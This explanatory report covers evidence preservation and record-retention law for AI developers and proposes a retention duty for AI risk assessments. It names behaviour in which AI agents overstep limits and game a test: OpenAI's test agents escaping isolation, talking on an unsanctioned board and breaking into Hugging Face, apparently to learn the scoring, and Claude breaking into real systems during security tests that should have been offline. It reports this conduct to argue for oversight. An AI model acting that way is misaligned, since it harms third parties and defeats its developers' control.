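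The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying. They rely partly on a rule that lets a judge treat a fact as proved against a party that disobeyed a court order, without finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of evidence. The plaintiffs therefore may not need to prove why OpenAI kept deleting logs, though a prosecutor would. OpenAI plainly knew about the lawsuit, but if it believed the order was unworkable or unfair to users, that belief would be evidence against a corrupt purpose.

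### Disappearing messages at xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and his social network X sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas in August 2025, claiming that integrating ChatGPT into Apple's devices broke antitrust law. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) told the court that xAI was destroying evidence by doing business over Signal and XChat, messaging apps that can erase messages automatically.

OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He wrote that senior staff discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that Musk set their messages to delete within a week. He added that more sensitive information stayed visible for less time. He did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

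The declaration is specific, and Musk has publicly praised XChat's "vanishing messages". But the man who made the declaration now works for OpenAI, and his account of Musk's motive is an impression formed over a few months. According to OpenAI, xAI denied using such apps for relevant messages, saying it was not aware of any. That denial proves little if the messages have disappeared. No ruling is known. Constantin (2026), *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, reports that the case against OpenAI was still going in September 2026, after xAI had dropped its claims against Apple.

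If the declaration is accurate, xAI's conduct was in one respect worse than Google's, because xAI's executives chose shorter timers for more sensitive messages. OpenAI must still show that xAI had a duty to preserve those messages. It points to June 2024, when Musk attacked the deal between Apple and OpenAI, but that day he threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies, not to sue. He did not publicly threaten to sue until August 2025, after the financial officer had left. However, companies usually plan a lawsuit for some time before filing it, and xAI already had to keep relevant messages about OpenAI because of its other suit.

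Judges have criticised the handling of Musk's own messages. In 2022 a Delaware court found it likely that people on Musk's side had let Signal messages auto-delete during the dispute over his purchase of Twitter. In September 2025 the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with his text messages, referring to what his side had handed over. Neither remark was a finding about xAI's records.

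Private notes can also become evidence. In the March 2026 order, Wang told OpenAI to give the newspapers and authors parts of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law reported.

### Apple's accusation

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets to OpenAI's new hardware business. One defendant, Chang Liu, is an iPhone engineer who moved to OpenAI in January and kept using an Apple-issued MacBook. On 31 August Apple told the court that the laptop contained evidence that Liu had "sent instructions for destroying evidence" to a colleague at OpenAI, who had agreed to follow them. This account comes from Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026).

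In a filing the same day, OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It said Liu had opened Apple's documents to help Apple employees with their work, and it put the blame on Apple's "sloppy procedures" for departing staff. These arguments mainly address the allegation of theft.

On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ruled on Apple's request for faster access to evidence. His order, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), gave more detail about the alleged deletion. Apple's expert had concluded that in June Liu told the colleague to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to "start using them" more. Restoring a device normally erases its data, and using it afterwards overwrites traces that investigators might otherwise recover. The defendants replied that Apple did not argue that either of them had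 deleted or restored anything.

Davila declined to decide between the experts on deletion. He found Apple's concern about losing logs and metadata "well-taken", a phrase that Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* also highlighted. Because of that risk, he ordered the defendants to hand over, within five days, the forensic copies they already had and, within two weeks, Liu's chats with the colleague. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that Apple won access to more information later that month, including about how OpenAI's employees used their devices.

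If someone urged a colleague to wipe a device to keep it out of court, section 1512(b) could apply even if the colleague did nothing, because the section covers attempts. But the alleged message dates from the month before Apple sued, so a prosecutor would have to show that the sender foresaw a particular federal case and was not just clearing an old work device for someone else to use. OpenAI would be guilty only if the sender acted as its employee and at least partly for its benefit.

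### The records of the Hugging Face break-in

During OpenAI's testing of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the incident (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 3 August 2026).

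OpenAI would have had to keep relevant records even without the letter, because it almost certainly expected litigation. The letter mainly makes it harder for anyone at the company to claim later that they did not realise the records mattered. It does not by itself trigger the main federal obstruction statutes, which protect federal investigations and proceedings. A purely state inquiry would depend on state law. That gap matters less now that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in October 2026. The subpoenas reportedly cover documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Anyone who destroyed those documents to hamper the inquiry could be prosecuted under section 1519.

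METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Counting them required logs of what each agent did and posted. METR also judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which would be difficult to conclude without the text they produced while working through the task.

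An AI agent can leave a step-by-step account of its work, if the developer stores it. Investigators in the earlier cases rarely had such a record. Nobody at Boeing recorded opening the door plug, and Volkswagen's engineers did not write down a reason each time they deleted a file. An agent's account may not match what drove its behaviour, however, and METR stated its conclusion about motive cautiously.

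The agents' logs also cannot show what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To prove that, the state will probably need older, more ordinary records, such as earlier test results and employees' messages about whether the agents' isolation would hold.

### Meta's edited presentation

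The closest example of a company editing safety research because of legal risk comes from social media. In August 2026, a federal jury in California was hearing a group of states' claims that Meta, which owns Instagram, had hidden the harms of its products. The states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety to reduce "litigation exposure risk". Instagram's chief executive testified, "This is all news to me," according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*.

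Taking figures out of a presentation does not destroy them if the research behind it survives, and lawyers may properly advise a client not to circulate a claim that the data cannot support. The stated reason for the edit weakens that defence because, as with Nancy Temple's suggestion that Andersen delete the word "misleading", the concern appears to have been how the document would look to an opponent. But reducing legal risk is a large part of an in-house lawyer's job. Prosecutors would have to prove that the lawyers meant to obstruct a federal matter, and no charge is known to have followed.

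The chief executive's surprise suggests another harm, which is that a manager who sees only the edited version of a safety finding may make a worse decision. That manager can also later say truthfully that nobody showed them the missing data. The same could happen at an AI developer if lawyers cut the most alarming test result from a summary before executives decided whether to release a model. The summary would look complete. An investigator would need the earlier draft or the lawyers' comments to discover the cut, and the company might well withhold the comments as privileged.

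## What AI developers must keep today

As of early December 2026, no American frontier AI law in force requires a developer to keep the full test results, drafts or internal objections behind its judgment that a model is safe. California requires developers to keep what they black out of the safety documents they publish. New York will have the same rule from 1 January 2027. It dropped a much broader rule before enforcing it. The European Union requires developers to keep more records for longer. Beyond these requirements, a developer can follow its own retention policy until an investigation or lawsuit is foreseeable.

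### California's five-year rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties.

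Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Developers may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The retention clause applies to the redacted parts. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that redacts something must describe and justify the redaction and "shall retain the unredacted information for five years". The clause gives no start date for the five years.

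Suppose a large developer tests whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus. Staff run 400 test conversations and two biologists score them. One biologist writes a memo objecting that the scoring was too lenient, and an early draft of the report reaches a more worrying conclusion than the final one. The company publishes the final report but blacks out the share of conversations in which the model was useful. It must keep that figure for five years, but it may delete the 400 transcripts, the score sheets, the draft and the memo, because none of them was part of a published document.

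If the company had omitted the sentence instead of blacking out the number, it would not have to keep the number. The law requires only summaries, so a developer that publishes a short, general one has to keep almost nothing.

SB 53 comes closest to preserving records of dissent in its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. That process creates records, but the act sets no period for keeping them. It also does not cover more common objections, such as a margin comment on a draft or a message to a manager.

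Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith is allowed if it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that expects to rely on this defence has a reason to keep the test results that supported its statement, even if it isn't required to, but a company whose tests contradicted its statement has a reason not to keep them.

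The retention clause gives no official a right to see the retained information, so California's attorney general would have to obtain it through a subpoena or a lawsuit. The penalty for failing to retain it is also uncertain. Large developers face up to $1 million per violation, but only for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. The act does not list failing to retain unredacted information among these violations, and smaller frontier developers face no penalty for any of them.

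The state might still be able to act against a deletion indirectly. If a large developer's framework promised to keep evaluation records for three years and the company deleted them after one, it would have broken its own framework, which is a listed violation. But a company can avoid that risk by promising nothing about records. The state might also be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, though nobody is known to have tried this. In November 2026, the state was still deciding how to implement SB 53, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

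### What New York dropped

The idea of keeping an unredacted copy comes from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to keep records of their tests, and to keep a complete copy of their safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was available and five years after that. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a year after the veto, as Pho recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

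New York's legislators put both requirements into the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in nearly the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The table compares the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) with the amendment published by the New York State Senate.

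| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep records | Developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | A complete copy, with records and dates of revisions | The parts blacked out of the published version |
| Tests | The specific tests and results behind an assessment, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure | Only test information blacked out of a published document |
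| Period | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Who may see the records | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see the safety plan on request | No right of access to the retained information |
| Penalty for not keeping them | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million for later violations | None listed |

The most important loss is the rule on recording tests. The December version required developers to "record, as and when reasonably possible" what they had tested and found, so a company could not have complied by writing nothing down, and New York could have sought a penalty for the lack of a record. Obstruction law has no such requirement, which is why nobody could be charged with destroying the missing removal record for Boeing's door plug.

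The March version also shortens the retention period. If a developer released a model in January 2027 and withdrew it in January 2030, the December version would have protected the test records until January 2035. The March version protects only what the company blacked out of the launch report, and the company can discard that material around January 2032. If a model stayed in use for more than five years, the company could discard these records while the model was still in use.

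Even the December version would have left gaps. It covered only tests used in a formal assessment, so staff could have run an exploratory test, disliked the result and left it out of the assessment. Records detailed enough to repeat a test would show how the company ran it, but not who objected to the conclusion or why managers accepted it. The state would have had a right to see the safety plan but not the test records, so the attorney general would still have needed a subpoena for those. But with the results on file, an investigator could at least have checked whether the published summary matched them.

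As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed the requirement in an amendment before the governor signed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The December version was written to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. It therefore seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed everything to 2027. Nobody is known to have enforced it in that time.

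A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the amended act and can adopt rules to implement it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". If the office made developers publish more, they would have more to black out, and the retention rule would automatically cover more. The office probably could not directly order developers to keep their test records, because the additional requirements the act allows it to consider are for reporting and publication, with no mention of retention.

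The federal government may also challenge the law. A week before Hochul signed the first version, President Donald Trump issued an executive order under which the government might sue states over burdensome AI laws. Davis Polk wrote that the order's effect on New York was still unclear. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

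### The European Union's ten-year rule

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. Article 53 requires them to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, including the results of their evaluations. Some open-source models are exempt. The act requires more for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. For these models, companies must document their evaluation methods and results in detail, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

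Article 53 of the EU AI Act does not set a retention period for documentation, but Article 54 sets one for developers outside the EU, including the American companies. They must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a company deleted its own copy, the representative would still have one.

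The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies which records developers of the riskiest models should keep. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

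Measure 10.1 of that chapter requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations they ran and the results, and the safety measures they adopted. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing any particular method of complying with the code. The measure gives no separate period for these decisions and reasons, so the ten-year period applies most clearly to the descriptions.

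A signatory doesn't have to store all this in one place and may compile it when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. That saves work, but the company can compile only the records it has kept. If the only record of a decision is in a chat that is automatically deleted after 30 days, someone will have to reconstruct it from memory, perhaps years later and after the AI Office has started asking questions.

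The European rules still do not ensure that developers keep the raw evidence. The developer writes the "detailed description" of an evaluation and chooses what to put in it. The code limits this choice in one respect. When signatories report on a model, they must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks later. A company that had already deleted its transcripts could not provide the extra samples. The rules do not cover drafts as such, and they cover an employee's objection only if it is part of the record of a key decision.

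The enforcement powers are much stronger than those in the American states. The AI Office can request the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, or fails to answer such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million.

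The duty to keep documentation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later under the act's timetable. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. As of early December 2026, no fine over a developer's records is known.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

In a memorandum of 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave federal prosecutors guidance on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, the term that a September executive order told agencies to use. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions,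 warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the AI system did.

The DOJ guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure, according to its cover page, as Smalley reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). It sets no retention period and gives nobody a right to inspect anything, so a company cannot violate it by deleting a file.

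The memorandum matters later, if prosecutors investigate the company for some other crime. They consider how good a company's compliance programme was when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to offer. A company with poor records might therefore get a worse settlement or face a charge it could otherwise have avoided. It would also find it harder to show that an employee had acted alone or that managers had responded to a warning. But the memorandum expressly states that a finding of deficient controls does not necessarily prove the state of mind most crimes require.

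Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight while no employee is working. If the deal turned out to be fraudulent, investigators would want to know what the company had told the agent to do. The memorandum suggests asking whether people independent of the project could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies.

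Zero data retention is one obstacle to such a reconstruction. Under this arrangement, the company providing an AI model does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers, with exceptions that vary by provider. Customers with confidential material, such as hospitals and law firms, often want this. The memorandum does not forbid it, but under the memorandum prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

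A law firm that summarised its own files under zero data retention, and still had the files and the summaries, could easily defend that choice. The company in Robinson's example would be in a weaker position if it had chosen zero data retention for an agent with authority to sign contracts and had kept no log of its own. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with a privacy law.

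The memorandum's most notable word for AI developers is "warnings". An engineer's message that a model is not ready for release is a warning, and neither California's retention clause nor New York's would cover it unless the company had published it with redactions. Companies can at least learn from the memorandum that prosecutors may one day look for such messages. But the memorandum concerns criminal investigations, and a developer can badly misjudge a model without committing a crime. The department's task force may also revise the guidance, and prosecutors have had no time to apply it.

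### Evaluation transcripts deleted after 90 days

Suppose a large American developer automatically deletes the transcripts of its safety tests after 90 days, keeping only the scores and a written summary. A transcript shows what the testers asked the model and everything it did in response. The company may have decent reasons for the policy. Transcripts of agents working for hours take up a lot of storage, and some contain instructions for cyberattacks or weapons that could be dangerous if leaked. Privacy is a weaker reason here than it was for ChatGPT users' chats, because staff or other AI models write most test prompts.

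This deletion is generally lawful in the United States when no inquiry is open or expected. California's rule would not prevent it, and neither will New York's when it takes effect, unless the company had blacked out part of a transcript in a published document. California could penalize a developer for breaking a promise in its own framework to keep transcripts longer. In Europe the company would still have to keep a detailed description of the tests and results. If it had signed the code, deleting every transcript would leave it unable to give the AI Office further samples.

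The December 2025 version of New York's law would not clearly have banned the policy either. The company would have had to keep the test questions, settings and results for years, but it could have argued that the scores were the "results" and that others could repeat the procedure without the transcripts.

A manager could be guilty under section 1519, even with no inquiry open, for shortening the retention period from a year to 90 days because the latest transcripts showed something a federal agency would want to see. The company must also suspend its deletion policy once it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

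If a state attorney general sends the developer a letter asking it to preserve evidence about a dangerous incident, the company can hardly deny that it expects litigation, even though the letter is not a court order. It must stop deleting transcripts that bear on the incident or risk sanctions in a later lawsuit. It may go on deleting transcripts of unrelated tests, but it may be safer to turn off automatic deletion for all transcripts until lawyers have worked out which ones are relevant.

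Someone who deliberately destroyed the transcripts after the letter could also commit a state crime. In California, it is a misdemeanour to destroy a record to prevent its use as evidence, knowing that it is about to be produced in a lawful investigation. In New York, tampering with evidence is a felony, even if the official proceeding has not yet begun. The federal statutes would apply only if the person also had a federal matter or proceeding in mind.

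The letter would come too late for the older transcripts. If it arrived on 1 September, the company could still preserve those made since early June, but a model released in June may have gone through its main safety tests in April. The company would have deleted the April transcripts lawfully, so no court could punish it for deleting them.

Once a company receives a federal subpoena, a legal demand for documents, it cannot lawfully delete transcripts the subpoena covers, even if its retention policy allows it. A court can hold a company in contempt for defying a grand jury's subpoena, but an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission must first ask a court to enforce its demand. An employee who deletes the transcripts to keep them from investigators commits obstruction.

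If the deletion timer kept running only because the legal department forgot to tell the engineers about the subpoena, that would probably not be obstruction. Prosecutors following the December memorandum would still ask why the company could not preserve evidence once an investigation had begun. The case for obstruction would be much stronger if a manager had read the subpoena on Monday and told an engineer to leave the timer on until Friday, when it was due to delete the worst transcripts.

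## What a retention duty for AI risk assessments would have to cover

The April transcripts in that example could have survived only under a rule that applied on the day of each test, before anyone had a reason to investigate. Auditors, stockbrokers, carmakers and nuclear plants in the United States already work under such rules. None of these rules would suit an AI developer unchanged, but they settle many of the issues that a rule for AI would have to address.

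### Rules in other industries

| Who | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors of public companies | Workpapers, and related messages and documents that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data | Seven years after the audit ends |
| Stockbrokers | Business communications, including internal ones, and ledgers | Three years for communications, six for ledgers |
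| Carmakers | Anything with information about malfunctions that may affect safety, including discussions in internal correspondence | Five years, which Congress told the regulator in 2015 to raise to at least ten |
| Nuclear plants | Evidence of work that affects quality, such as inspection and test results | Until the plant's licence ends, unless another period applies |

Audits are the closest parallel, because an audit ends in a judgment that outsiders have to take largely on trust. Section 1520 of the criminal code requires auditors to keep their workpapers for five years. The SEC proposed the same period for a wider set of records in *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2002), then chose seven years in its final rule of the same name (2003).

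Under that rule, Rule 2-06, an auditor must keep records that support the final conclusions and also records that are inconsistent with them on a significant matter (eCFR, *Retention of audit and review records*). This includes documents about "differences in professional judgment". Arthur Andersen's policy had been to keep only what supported the final opinion.

The SEC first wanted auditors to keep anything that "cast doubt" on their conclusions. It narrowed the wording because of concern that this would cover "virtually every exchange of ideas on any topic" (SEC press release, 2003). A retention rule for AI risk assessments would need a similar limit.

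The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise auditors, goes further and sets a standard for the quality of the file. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand what the team did, found and concluded, and who did the work and when. The team must also record serious disagreements and how it resolved them. For an AI developer, the equivalent reader would be a capable evaluator from outside the company.

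The rule for stockbrokers, SEC Rule 17a-4, is stricter about tampering. A broker can store electronic records on a system that prevents overwriting. Since 2023 it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and that can recreate the original. CertFuel's *Records to Be Preserved*, a study guide for brokers' exams, says that a third party or an executive must also agree to give the SEC access.

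Regulators can enforce this rule without proving what a lost message contained. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that staff, including managers, had sent on WhatsApp and personal phones.

Part 576 of the federal transport regulations requires carmakers to keep the records they have, but it does not require engineers to create any. The nuclear rule requires plants to create inspection and test records that identify the inspector, the result, whether it was acceptable and what the plant did about any deficiency. A plant that never made such a record has therefore violated the rule.

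### What METR could and could not check

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the dangers of its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). METR reviewed two parts of the report with very different levels of access.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

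Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore probably have formed too favourable a view. But Anthropic also wrote the internal version, and the reviewers could not tell from it how the company had picked those examples or whether they were typical of what it had found.

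METR received much more evidence on the other part, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026 Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. From its own analysis of this material, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reviewer who had received only the 1.9 figure could not have discovered how much it depended on that assumption.

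The public and private versions of the report also differed. In public, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

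Readers of METR's findings can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

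Anthropic chose to give this access and could turn down individual requests. In October it went further and began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to a report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026) on a Japanese news site. A company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, and even a reviewer with full access sees only the records the company has kept.

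Some of what METR received in earlier reviews was written for those reviews. For a review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic supplied written answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). Such answers are useful, but their writers know what the reviewer is trying to find out, so the answers cannot replace a message that an engineer sent before the release.

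Anthropic's own experience is the best argument for keeping raw transcripts. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the evidence of the January break-in would have been gone by May.

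### Safety cases and the evidence under them

Much recent work on AI oversight concerns safety cases, which *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) defines as clear, assessable arguments that a system is safe in a given context. Anthropic's report has a similar form. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims. Four smaller claims support the claim that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely. One relies on experience with earlier models, and another on Anthropic's tests of its current models.

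A well-argued safety case can obscure gaps in its evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The contractor, BAE Systems, had not disclosed those figures to its customer at the meeting about accepting the work. Anyone with access to the hazard log could have counted the open and unclassified hazards.

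Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that AI companies are ready for formal verification. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that their safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can form their own view. METR's reviews support her view. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

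A retention duty should therefore cover the tests and discussions behind the decision, including those that the developer leaves out of its safety case. If the duty covered only the evidence cited in the safety case, the developer could reduce what it has to keep by citing less.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares options for who should review a company, what the reviewers should see and how much they should publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that rise from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A file that the company compiles about itself can support an ordinary audit, but it cannot provide the highest level of assurance on its own, because a dishonest company could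 leave things out.

### The design choices

Requiring the company to create some records before it knows the results would partly solve the omission problem. Medical journals do this by refusing to publish most clinical trials that the researchers did not register in advance. An AI developer could likewise list its planned safety tests before running them, and its software could number and log each run automatically. If the records span runs 1 to 400 but 112 to 140 are missing, a reviewer can see the gap. Staff could still run exploratory tests, which the log would also record.

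People have to write the other records. The person with authority to decide should sign a statement of what they decided, what evidence they relied on and which objections they rejected. Staff who worked on the assessment should be able to add objections, and the person who decided should have to answer each one in a sentence or two. The audit rules suggest keeping messages that contradict the conclusion on a significant matter, such as a claim that the scoring was too lenient, but not messages asking when the scores will be ready.

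The file should close before the release decision, because its main purpose is to show what the company knew at that point. Halliburton could not recover that kind of evidence by rerunning its simulations. Auditors had 45 days after issuing their report to assemble the final file, until a 2024 revision of the board's standard cut this to 14. They may add to the file later, but must date each addition, name its author and give the reason. An AI developer could follow the same rule for incidents that emerge after release.

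Public release is also too late to be the only trigger. A company's own staff may use a model for weeks or months first, and some models never go on sale. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful dates in METR's work was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a review of one model at its release. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A workable duty would require a company to open a file when a model goes into wide internal use and to add a snapshot of the company's safeguards every few months.

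People can still change a file after it is closed. In 2016 the oversight board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case that included altering workpapers before an inspection. Such changes are easy to detect with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if even one letter of the document does. On release day the developer could send the hash of every document in the file to an outside body. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents, but it could show years later whether a document had changed since that day. Hashes cannot reveal a document that never went into the file, so the numbered log matters too.

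The developer can keep the file if another party holds its hashes. Storing a second copy elsewhere protects against accidents and outright destruction but also gives thieves another target. A second copy would make the most sense for the decision record, the objections and the scores, which are small and relatively safe to move.

The retention period should depend on how long harm can take to surface. Volkswagen began developing its defeat device in 2006 and admitted it in 2015, so a five-year rule would have let it discard most of the early records. AI models are replaced faster than cars, but companies build new models partly from what they learned with old ones, and a lawsuit can start years after an injury. A period of ten years after release, or five years after the model goes out of use, whichever is later, would be in line with the longer of the existing rules.

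A regulator needs a right to inspect the file without first suspecting a crime, as the SEC has with brokers. It could do so without making the file public. The oversight board, for example, keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. Evaluators like METR could work under the regulator's authority, so that the company could not decline their requests.

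### The file for one model release

A large developer about to release a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might have run 2 million short question-and-answer tests and 200,000 tests in which the model works as an agent. These figures are estimates for a demanding case, and no company has published comparable ones.

| Item | Contents | Size in gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
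| Identity and settings | Hash of the exact model tested, its instructions, the safeguards switched on, the dates of internal use | Under 1 |
| Test materials | The list of planned tests, the questions, the scoring rules, the simulated computers in which agents worked | 500 |
| Transcripts | Everything the model received and wrote, with times and tool use | 880 |
| Agents' output | Programs, images and other files that agents made | 4,000 |
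| Scores | Each mark, who or what gave it, and any later change | 5 |
| Drafts and discussion | Versions of the assessment, comments, relevant messages | 15 |
| Objections and decision | Signed objections, the replies, the decision and who made it | Under 1 |
| The model itself | Its parameters, so that somebody can repeat a test | 2,000 |

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up about four bytes each. The short tests use 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 10 billion tokens, or 40 gigabytes. Agent runs are longer, at 500,000 tokens each, and produce 400 gigabytes. The table doubles the sum to 880 gigabytes to allow for timestamps and records of tool use. The estimate for the agents' own files assumes 20 megabytes a run, and the model takes up two bytes per parameter.

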